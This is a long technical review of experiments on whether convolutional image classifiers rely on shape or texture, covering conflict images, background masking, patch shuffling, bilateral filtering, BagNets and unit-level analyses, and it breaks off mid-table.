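Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this by fading the background of the conflict images to white in six steps. They also changed the task to resemble experiments with young children. Each trial had a reference image, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The network was counted as choosing whichever of the two produced activations more similar to the reference image's in the second-to-last layer. With the original background, ResNet-50 chose the shape match in 2 per cent of trials. Its shape bias rose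 with every step, and with a white background it chose the shape match slightly more often than the texture match.

But an untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape more often than texture, even with the original background, so a network can evidently get a high score in this task without having learned anything. Two images with the same outline in the same place share many pixels, which may be enough to make their activations similar. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because all the models still chose shape more than half the time when the researchers moved the objects to random positions on white backgrounds.

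*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) avoids this problem by keeping Geirhos and colleagues' scoring and changing only the images. The last column below gives the shape bias of a ResNet-50 on the changed images. The other columns can be calculated from this bias and the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

| Images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
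|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Landscape behind the object | 32% | 26% | 41% | 55.2% |
| Background removed | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| Background removed, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |
| Background removed, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89.1% |

Removing the background more than tripled the shape answers and turned a strong preference for texture into a clear preference for shape. Even with a landscape behind the object, the network classified images by shape slightly more often than by texture. This matters because a plain background might make outlines unusually easy to see.

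The effect also appears in networks other than ResNet-50. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models on original and masked conflict images and found that masking the background consistently and substantially increased shape bias. It raised the score about as much as training a network on stylized images did. The masked images contain no more information about shape than the originals, so a higher score can't by itself show that a network is better at recognising shape.

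Geirhos and colleagues' original study already hinted at this. In a control experiment, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks favored texture less strongly. They gave this result less weight because a filled silhouette separates texture and shape less clearly than style transfer does. It also lacks the contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes.

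One experiment that changed the texture only on the object points the other way. *3DB* (2021) describes software that renders three-dimensional models, so researchers can change an object's surface without style transfer. They covered eight objects with seven animal-skin textures. Among images that a network had classified correctly with the normal surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95 per cent, about equally for all seven textures. Surface appearance can therefore greatly affect classification even when the texture does not extend to the background. The fall in accuracy does not show that the network preferred the texture's class, though, because labelling a zebra-striped mug "vase" would also count as an error.

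### Did the icons steer people towards shape?

The answer screen may have biased the human comparison toward shape. Burgert and colleagues point out that its 16 icons showed silhouettes. Someone who saw a cat's outline and elephant skin for a fifth of a second, and was unsure which to report, might have picked the icon whose outline matched.

Repeating the experiment with written class names instead of icons could measure this effect. Burgert and colleagues used written names, but with different images. Geirhos and colleagues asked ten other people to ignore shape and click on the texture's class, and these participants still showed a substantial shape bias. This suggests that people find shape hard to ignore, but the icons were the same and may also have influenced the answers.

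A simpler explanation may be that people often chose the cat because they couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in conflict images, participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time on average, and the texture only 42 per cent.

These figures give a rough idea of how someone with no preference between shape and texture would score. If recognising the shape and recognising the texture are independent, this person would recognise both in 33 per cent of images, only the shape in 45 per cent and only the texture in 9 per cent. If they chose at random when both were clear and otherwise chose the one they recognised, their shape bias would be about 71 per cent, so 50 per cent is the wrong baseline for people. The observed 95.9 per cent is still much higher, and I think most of the remaining gap reflects a real preference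 for shape, although the survey and the laboratory experiment were too different for an exact comparison.

### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. In Kim and colleagues' example, one network identifies the shape correctly 8 per cent of the time and the texture 2 per cent, while another does so 80 and 20 per cent of the time. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

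When the objects in the masked images shrank from half size to quarter size, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 87.7 to 89.1 per cent, but its shape answers fell from 50 to 38 per cent of all images. The score rose only because texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's first three choices are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records its second choice, "cat". When they allowed all of ImageNet's classes, convolutional networks named the shape's class on average 4 per cent of the time and the texture's 21 per cent. About three-quarters of the answers matched neither. ResNet-50's shape bias, however, hardly changed, at 19 per cent with all classes and 22 per cent with the shorter list. The restriction matters more for judging how well networks recognise these images than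 for judging whether they favour shape or texture.

Doshi and colleagues propose an absolute test of global shape. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The nine classes include lizards and turtles. A network scores a point only if it recognises both animals in a pair. A network whose answer depended only on the pieces, not their arrangement, would give the same answer for both pictures and so could never score.

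ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 12 of 72 pairs, compared with about one expected from guessing. Three BagNets, which can't relate distant parts of an image, got between one and four pairs right. The best models were vision transformers trained either without labels or on images paired with text, and one of these got 56 right. Several kinds of training that greatly increase shape bias, including training on stylized images, improved results on this test little or not at all.

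ResNet-50's low score is evidence that it makes little use of global shape, but not necessarily that it relies on texture. It could instead be using local shape, since a patch a quarter of the picture's width can contain an eye or an ear. The pictures also look like paintings, which may have lowered the score of a network trained on photographs.

### Kim and colleagues' replacement test

Kim and colleagues built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, to deal with these problems together. Of its 20 classes, ten are easy for people to recognise by shape (such as clock, hourglass and iPod) and ten by texture (such as strawberry, cheetah, dishrag and brain coral). Each class has 300 source images, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web.

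Each new image shows either the shape or the texture of a single class. For a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior to suppress the texture and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. The texture image of a brain coral, for example, shows its winding ridges but not its rounded edge. People then check the images and remove any that are unclear or show traces of the other cue.

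To score a network, the researchers rank all its classes from most to least likely and find the rank r of the right one. They then average 1/r over the N images for each cue:

S = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_shape

T = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_texture

texture preference = T / (S + T)

S is called shape sensitivity and T is called texture sensitivity. If the right class ranks first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the average reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 = 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and hundredth place as equally wrong.

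A survey of 66 people showed that the new images are much clearer than the old ones. Participants recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement between people exceeds chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. For shapes, κ was 0.98 with the new images and 0.73 with the old ones. For textures, it was 0.80 with the new images and 0.29 with the old ones. If all classes are equally common among the answers, two people agreed on the texture about four times in five with the new images and about one time in three with the old ones.

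Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. The table gives the sensitivities they report for several networks. I calculated the preferences on the new images from these sensitivities, so they can differ slightly from the reported preferences.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Texture preference, new images | Texture preference, old images |
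|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Inception v3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

BagNet-9 is a useful check because its receptive fields, only nine pixels wide, should be too small for it to recognise shapes, and it hardly does. Among the convolutional networks, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture.

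The order of the networks also changes. AlexNet had a lower texture preference than VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on the old images, but it has a higher one on the new images. Even on the old images, AlexNet's texture preference was 0.57 in Geirhos and colleagues' study and 0.74 in Kim and colleagues', perhaps because the two groups used differently trained copies of the network.

### Does the choice of classes build in the answer?

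Kim and colleagues chose ten classes for their distinctive texture and ten for their distinctive shape, so a network that had learned to use the most helpful cue for each class would do well on both groups. One would expect such a network to score near 0.5.

A network might recognise brain coral almost entirely by its ridges and hourglasses almost entirely by their outline. If its texture sensitivity were 0.9 for coral and its shape sensitivity were 0.9 for hourglasses, its texture preference would be 0.5. That average would not show how heavily the network relies on texture for coral, the only one of the two classes with a biological surface pattern like those at issue here. Measuring that reliance would require the network's scores for coral ridges without an outline and for a coral outline without ridges.

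Kim and colleagues also tried classes without such a distinctive cue. Four groups of training methods that they expected to increase shape preference did so significantly on their chosen classes, but none did on the ambiguous ones. They see this as a reason to use distinctive classes, which makes sense for comparing networks. But it is also a reason to be cautious about applying the results to snakes, where skin pattern, head shape and posture may all help identify the animal.

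The old test also had a selection problem, because it used only textures that all four networks already recognised. Neither set of classes is a random sample of ImageNet, so neither score reliably measures the network's general preference.

The two scores also measure different things. In the old test, each picture contains both cues, and the score depends on which one determines the network's answer. In the new test, each picture has one cue, and the score compares how well the network does with each. A network could recognise ridges and outlines equally well on their own and still classify by the ridges whenever the two conflict. So the scores don't contradict each other, and better images can't fully explain the drop from 0.77 to 0.49.

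### How much of the preference remains

Networks can classify some things from texture alone. On Kim and colleagues' rearranged patches, which contain no outline, convolutional networks ranked the right class first among all of ImageNet's classes 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the contour drawings. This difference doesn't establish that texture matters more, because a patch of a photograph is closer to the training images than a white line drawing is.

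It is much less certain how strongly networks prefer texture when shape and texture conflict. Removing the background lowered ResNet-50's texture share from 79 to 34 per cent. A figure such as "78 per cent texture-biased" therefore depends on the images and the scoring rule as well as the network.

The dispute is still open. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that standard convolutional networks consistently favour texture over global shape when the two conflict in simple, controlled images. It attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments of contour. This fits Doshi and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 rarely recognises both arrangements of the same pieces. It is also compatible with Burgert and colleagues' view that these networks depend mainly on local shape, since a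 network can neglect global shape without relying on texture.

### From answers to filters

A conflict image shows only the network's final answer. If ResNet-50 classifies the cat as an elephant, some of its filters must have responded to something in the elephant skin, but the answer doesn't show which ones or what they responded to. It could have been the wrinkles, their spacing, the grey colour or a combination of these.

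The answer also depends on how later layers weigh the filters' responses. If elephant-skin filters contribute 6 points and cat-shape filters contribute 5, the answer is "elephant". Increasing the weight on the shape filters by 30 per cent raises their contribution to 6.5 and changes the answer to "cat", even though every filter responds as before. A network with a strong shape bias may therefore have as many texture filters as one with a strong texture bias.

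To connect the two levels, researchers could record mid-level activations for a conflict image and both of its source images. To test a supposed scale filter, they might combine the outline of a frog with the skin of a king snake. If the filter responded as strongly to the scaly frog as to the snake, and only weakly to the ordinary frog, its response would depend on the skin, regardless of which animal the network named.

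## Removing texture or shape from an image

Cue suppression measures how much a network depends on a cue in ordinary photographs. Researchers weaken one cue, leave the others as intact as they can, and record how far accuracy falls. Conflict images instead show which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture indicate different classes, which rarely happens in photographs of real animals.

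A network can give one cue more weight than another and still classify images correctly without it. In the earlier example, elephant skin contributed 6 points and a cat's outline 5, so the network answered "elephant". If 4 points are enough to win, the same network will still recognise an ordinary cat after someone smooths away its fur. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a mismatch between tests that put cues in conflict and tests that remove one. Training on stylized images raises a network's shape bias in conflict tests, but a network trained this way lost accuracy much as an ordinary one did when researchers cut photographs into pieces and shuffled or rotated them.

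### Altering one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues chose two transformations for each of three cues:

- **Shape:** Patch shuffling cuts an image into a square grid and moves the pieces to random places. Patch rotation turns each piece but leaves it in its place.
- **Texture:** Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A bilateral filter does the same but gives less weight to pixels of a different colour.
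- **Colour:** Greyscale conversion removes colour, and channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values.

For a pixel p and its neighbours q, the bilateral filter computes

new value at p = Σ w(p, q) · I(q) / Σ w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−distance² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−colour difference² / 2σ_c²)

A pixel just inside a dark outline therefore gets its new value mainly from pixels on the same side of the outline. This removes faint mottling and keeps strong edges fairly sharp.

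The researchers checked the transformations on 800 ImageNet photographs with two measures of texture and two of shape. The texture measures are local variance, which is the variation in brightness within windows 11 pixels wide, and high-frequency energy, which is the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape measures are edge similarity, which compares edge maps from before and after the transformation, and gradient correlation, which measures whether brightness still rises and falls in the same places. A score of 1 means no loss.

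| Transformation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The bilateral filter keeps shape best, but it also leaves about half of the texture. Shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Its perfect texture scores are less reassuring than they look, because the formulas cap both texture measures at 1, which would hide any fine detail added by the new edges where unrelated pieces meet.

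### Twenty people and twelve networks

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bird, car and chair. They mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Each photograph had five versions: the original, a 3-by-3 shuffle to remove global shape, a 6-by-6 shuffle to remove local shape, a bilateral-filtered version and a greyscale version.

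Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. The pictures appeared as briefly as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, but participants chose from an alphabetical list of written category names or clicked "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability.

The table shows relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. "Basic" and "modern" refer to two ways of training the same ResNet-50 architecture.

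| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
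| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The last two networks are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with most of the fine texture removed, but only 28 per cent after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The conclusion depends on the 6-by-6 shuffle. ResNet-50 lost slightly more from the bilateral filter than from the 3-by-3 shuffle, so by these measures texture mattered at least as much as global shape. The strict scoring rule also makes the drop under the 6-by-6 shuffle look somewhat worse. When the researchers took the most likely category instead, the figure rose from 28 to 36 per cent, though the order of the cues stayed the same.

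Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's relative accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle without changing the architecture. Part of the gain may come from training on images that resemble the shuffled ones, since the modern recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such resemblance between training and test images may affect their results.

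### Coarse categories hide some reliance on texture

Telling a bird from a car requires less surface detail than telling one kind of snake from another. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy after bilateral filtering was 62 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for 16 categories. After the 6-by-6 shuffle, it was 24 per cent.

The shuffle hurt classification more than the filter did in 88 per cent of the classes, which leaves about 120 where it did not. These may include the sidewinder and the American alligator, the two texture-reliant reptiles mentioned earlier, but the study gives no figures for single classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall are among the classes that depend unusually little on local shape. Corn is a helpful comparison for scaled skin because its rows of kernels look much the same when rearranged.

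The training images also matter. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on five collections of aerial and satellite images, with classes such as farmland and beach. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the original images score 1:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

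Suppressing texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five collections, while suppressing shape lowered it less than it did for everyday photographs. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced the accuracy loss from removing texture or colour by up to 20 per cent. Networks for medical images depended more on colour. A convolutional network can therefore learn to rely heavily on texture if its classes differ mainly in texture, as some snakes do.

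### Edges that shuffling adds

Shuffling breaks up contours, but it also adds a grid of false edges to the image. To test the effect of the grid alone, Burgert and colleagues copied strips two pixels wide from the borders in a shuffled image and laid them over the unshuffled original.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy with borders only | Accuracy after full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
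| ResNet-50, basic | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 8 by 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

The full shuffle always did more damage than the borders alone, so the borders can't explain the whole effect. But the seven lines in each direction of an 8-by-8 grid reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost half, though they cover only 12 per cent of the image. The researchers didn't run this control for the 6-by-6 grid. Its result would probably lie between 81 and 54 per cent, so the borders alone could do as much damage as the bilateral filter. Modern training hardly improved ResNet-50's result on the 8-by-8 grid, even though it includes practice with pasted rectangles. The borders had little effect on ConvNeXtV2, so its large loss after shuffling is clearer evidence that it needs intact contours.

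The form of the pieces also matters. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of shuffling on 43 networks. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with 64 square pieces, but 34 per cent with diamond-shaped pieces of similar size. Both versions preserve the texture inside each piece, so much of the difference must come from how they cut up and rearrange the image.

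The researchers' preferred method scatters 32 points over the image and assigns every pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into irregular cells. It then fills each cell with a random crop of the same photograph. The average cell has the area of a square 40 pixels wide, almost the same as a piece in the 6-by-6 grid. To remove texture instead, the researchers spread colour along edges but not across them, in 16,384 small steps.

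These transformations gave the opposite result to Burgert and colleagues' experiment. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, correctly classified 85 per cent of the images made of irregular pieces and only 33 per cent of those without texture, compared with 99 per cent of the originals. The random crops can show the same part of an animal several times, which may help the network. Spreading the colour so many times also alters an image much more than the bilateral filter does.

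Heinert and colleagues found that their measure ranked networks much as the conflict-image test does, with a correlation of 0.91. This is weaker support for texture bias than it seems, because they had compared several methods partly by how well each agreed with that test. The correlation was only 0.27 for square pieces and −0.30 for diamonds.

### Matching the damage

A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling destroys more useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare shape and texture at equal levels of damage. They also point out that the existing checks are flawed, because moving a picture five pixels to the side sharply lowers both shape scores even though every object stays as recognisable as before.

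They describe each image by the strength of its detail at several scales and positions, using fixed formulas rather than a neural network. They then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs, and calculate

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to remove texture and bent them like a sheet of rubber to disrupt shape, at many strengths. They measured damage as the fractional drop in J, so if J is 4 for the originals and 3 after blurring, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

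But they changed the transformations as well as the measure. At one representative setting, bending lowered edge similarity to 0.22 and gradient correlation to 0.02, about as low as the 6-by-6 shuffle does. ResNet-50 nevertheless kept 72 per cent of its accuracy after bending, compared with 28 per cent after Burgert and colleagues' shuffle. The scoring rules and possibly the training differed, but the gap is large. Bending moves contours but keeps them continuous, whereas shuffling cuts them into pieces, and ResNet-50 seems to lose far less accuracy when contours are displaced than when they are broken.

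Blurring isn't a pure test of texture either, since it softens the rim of an eye as well as the fur around it. The damage measure may also overstate the effect of altering an image, because Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 combined features to the same 800 photographs that they later altered. Some of the original separation may therefore reflect details of those photographs, and even a harmless change could reduce it. They found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but the result still depends on the features they chose.

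Together, the three studies support the claim that many convolutional networks need continuous detail within small regions of an image but can do without much of its large-scale arrangement. This claim is narrower than any of the studies' own conclusions. How much of the local detail counts as texture depends on the transformation.

### Networks that see only small patches

BagNets offer a way to remove global arrangement without adding any borders. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 by replacing most of its three-pixel-wide filters with filters one pixel wide. This limits the receptive field to q pixels. The network scores every patch separately for each class and averages the scores:

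score(class) = (1/P) · Σ score(class, patch)

P is the number of patches. Moving the patches around would not change the average, so the network can't use their arrangement. Even so, BagNets come fairly close to ResNet-50 with 33-pixel patches and match AlexNet with 17-pixel patches, as the figures given earlier show.

This may be compatible with ResNet-50's collapse after the 6-by-6 shuffle, even though the pieces there are 37 pixels wide. A BagNet uses overlapping patches from all over the image, and most of these would straddle a border in a shuffled image. For a patch q pixels wide, about ((37 − q + 1)/37)² of the positions avoid every border.

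| Patch width (pixels) | Positions without a border |
|---|---|
| 9 | 61% |
| 17 | 32% |
| 33 | 2% |

So the shuffle would spoil nearly every patch that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches uses, even though that network has no access to global shape. ResNet-50's fall to 28 per cent is therefore to be expected if it relied on features 20 to 40 pixels wide. These could be eyes and ears, or patterns made of several scales. The fall is some evidence for local shape, because a pattern that looks the same on both sides of a border should suffer less than an eye cut in half. But the neighbouring piece in a shuffled photograph is often background, which would interrupt the pattern too.

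BagNets also show which patches matter. Eyes and legs were strong evidence for animals, and beaks for flamingos, which fits the emphasis on local shape. For the tench, one of ImageNet's fish classes, the patches with the strongest evidence often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the camera. A network could therefore recognise a scaly fish while relying little on its scales.

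*Shape or Texture* (2021) found that BagNets with smaller receptive fields have more units that encode texture and fewer that encode shape. Results from BagNets don't establish how ordinary networks behave, so Brendel and Bethge compared the two directly. In a BagNet, hiding two distant parts of an image lowers the class score by exactly the sum of the drops from hiding each part alone. If hiding either wheel of a bicycle lowers the score by 2 points, hiding both lowers it by 4. In a network that needs at least one wheel, the score might drop by 1 point when either is hidden and by 6 when both are. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks, including ResNets, combined distant parts more.

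### Texturized photographs

Brendel and Bethge also scrambled ImageNet photographs with Gatys and colleagues' method of texture synthesis, which keeps a photograph's Gram matrices but not its layout. People found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. VGG-16 kept 88 per cent of its original accuracy, close to the 83 per cent that ResNet-50 kept after the 3-by-3 shuffle. Both results suggest that these networks need little information about global shape to classify images.

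The experiment is less informative about texture and local shape. Synthesis avoids the border problem by creating a continuous image, but it can preserve an entire eye or snout. It also matches statistics from VGG's own layers, which favours VGG-16 in the test. Brendel and Bethge note that texturizing works poorly with ResNets and DenseNets, possibly because these networks combine distant parts of the image more. VGG-16's score is therefore a poor guide to ResNet-50's.

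### Outlines without texture

Baker, Lu and colleagues tested outlines more directly, mostly with VGG-19, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. This conflict test keeps the texture off the background.

VGG-19 gave the shape's class a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. A later article, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, says the networks classify by texture when shape and texture conflict, which fits the results for animals but not for man-made objects. Even for animals, the evidence for texture is modest, because the texture's class was among the network's five best guesses for only 4 of the 20 images, and often the network recognised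 neither cue.

The difference matters for the 2025 experiment because 11 of its 16 categories are man-made. If networks use outlines mainly for tools and vehicles, the average over all categories is a poor guide to how they classify reptiles. Burgert and colleagues' results for the sidewinder and the alligator are consistent with this.

Baker and colleagues then removed the conflicting texture. The table shows how often VGG-19 included the right class among its five best guesses.

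| Images | Right class in top five |
|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Line outlines | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |

The silhouettes had the same outlines in all three colours, so the large differences in recognition between colours show how much surface appearance can interfere with the use of shape. With black silhouettes, VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 man-made objects and 7 of the 20 animals.

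Baker and colleagues tested whether VGG-19 used the overall shape of an outline or its local curves. They took six silhouettes that the network recognised and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most local curves. In the other, they gave the whole outline a saw-tooth edge, which destroyed the local curves but kept the overall shape.

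| Alteration | VGG-19, right class in top five | People, one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Saw-tooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Six images are a small sample, and silhouettes contain no texture, so the experiment shows what VGG-19 can use, not what it requires to classify a photograph. Still, Burgert and colleagues found much the same distinction between local and global shape seven years later, using a different method and network.

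The errors also show that local shape and texture can be hard to distinguish. VGG-19 often labelled the saw-tooth silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. The small teeth along the outline apparently had the same effect as curly fur, which most people would call a texture.

### What the transformations do to scales

None of these experiments tested scaled skin separately. The 6-by-6 shuffle would break up every 50-pixel scale but, by a rough calculation, leave about two-thirds of 8-pixel scales whole.

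The effect of the bilateral filter depends on contrast. Burgert and colleagues used a window 12 pixels across, with σ_c at 170 and σₛ at 75. Since σₛ is much larger than the window, the filter weights pixels almost entirely by colour difference rather than distance. Grey stripes, with six bright pixels followed by two dark ones, can serve as a simple stand-in for rows of scales. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the colour difference is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, as in OpenCV.

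| Difference between scale and gap | Contrast left by bilateral filter | Contrast left by Gaussian blur (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | about 25% |
| 100 | 47% | about 25% |
| 150 | 89% | about 25% |

The filter almost erases faint scales but leaves strongly outlined ones nearly intact. Blur weakens both equally. With 50-pixel scales, both transformations would do little more than soften the rims.

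Suppose now that a network recognises a snake entirely by its scales. The same dependence could produce three different results, depending on the photograph:

| Scales in the photograph | 6-by-6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Apparent reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and faint | Most stay whole | Removes nearly all | Texture |
| Small and strongly outlined | Most stay whole | Leaves most | Little on either |
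| Large | Breaks up all | Leaves nearly all | Local shape |

A finding of "local shape, not texture" can therefore still mean that the network depends on scales, especially in close-ups. The borders also add straight false edges across the skin, which may excite edge filters and disturb the spacing of the scales. A filter that responds to several scales at once may then stop responding, even when the scales are small and stay whole.

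The network's high reliance on texture for sidewinders may come from the snake's small, faint scales or from the sand on which it is often photographed, because the filter smooths both. Researchers could separate the two by filtering only the animal in one set of copies and only the background in another. If accuracy fell mainly when they filtered the animal, they could smooth its body but not its head, and compare the drop in accuracy with that from smoothing an equal area of sand.

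## Removing filters and changing the training

Smoothing a snake's scales also makes the photograph look unusual, and a network may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can instead leave the photograph unchanged and change the network. They can switch off selected units (ablation), or train the same architecture differently and see whether it still relies on texture.

### Estimating how much of a layer encodes texture

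Before switching off texture units, one has to find them. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues do this with pairs of pictures that share either a shape or a texture. They took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with hand-marked outlines, and used style transfer to give each photograph five different textures. A woven bird and a dotted bird made from the same photograph share a shape, while a woven bird and a woven bus share a texture. The estimate takes four steps:

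1. Run many pairs through the network and record every unit's activation for both pictures.
2. For each unit, calculate the correlation ρ between the two pictures' activations, once across the shape pairs and once across the texture pairs. If a unit gives 5, 1 and 3 for the first pictures of three pairs and 4, 0 and 2 for the second ones, ρ is 1.
3. Add up the correlations of all units to get one score for shape and one for texture. A third score, equal to the number of units, stands for everything else.
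4. Turn the three scores s into shares of the layer:

share(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The paper does not specify how it scales the scores before the last step, but its results fit a version that divides them by the number of units. A layer with four units would then work out as follows:

```
               shape    texture    other
unit 1          0.1       0.9
unit 2          0.0       0.8
unit 3          0.6       0.1
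unit 4          0.1       0.2
sum             0.8       2.0       4
divided by 4    0.2       0.5       1
share          21.9%     29.5%     48.6%
```

Half of these units follow texture closely, but texture's share is only 29.5 per cent. The shares can therefore be used to compare layers and networks, but they don't measure the fraction of units that follow texture.

The index also can't fall to zero. The two pictures in a shape pair always have different textures, so with five textures, a unit that responds only to texture has a shape correlation of −0.25. By the calculation above, a layer made up only of such units would still have a shape share of 12.5 per cent.

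The table gives the shares for two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one on a stylized version of it described below.

| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, stylized | Texture, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

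Texture has a larger share than shape at every stage of the ImageNet-trained network, but the gap shrinks with depth. Training on stylized images has almost no effect before stage 4. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the gap is narrower, with 27.0 per cent for texture and 20.6 per cent for shape in conv3. The gap nearly closes after conv5 and widens again in the classification layers.

Islam and colleagues also tested more directly whether ResNet-50's activations contain an outline, by training a small add-on network to use them to mark each pixel as object or background. With stage 1 activations, the marked area had an average IoU of 45 per cent with the real object, slightly less than the 48 per cent from the last stage of an untrained network. The 12.5 per cent of shape in stage 1 is therefore probably just the floor of the index. With stage 4 activations, the average IoU was 71 per cent.

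The network learns about outlines early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, a more powerful add-on had reached 97 per cent of its final score for separating objects from the background and 88 per cent of its final score for giving each pixel the right class.

### Removing shape and texture units

Islam and colleagues then ranked the 2,048 units in the last stage by how strongly they encode shape, texture or neither, and set the top 300 units in one ranking to zero. The table shows the add-on networks' IoU scores as percentages.

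| Units removed | Outline, ImageNet | Class of each pixel, ImageNet | Outline, stylized | Class of each pixel, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
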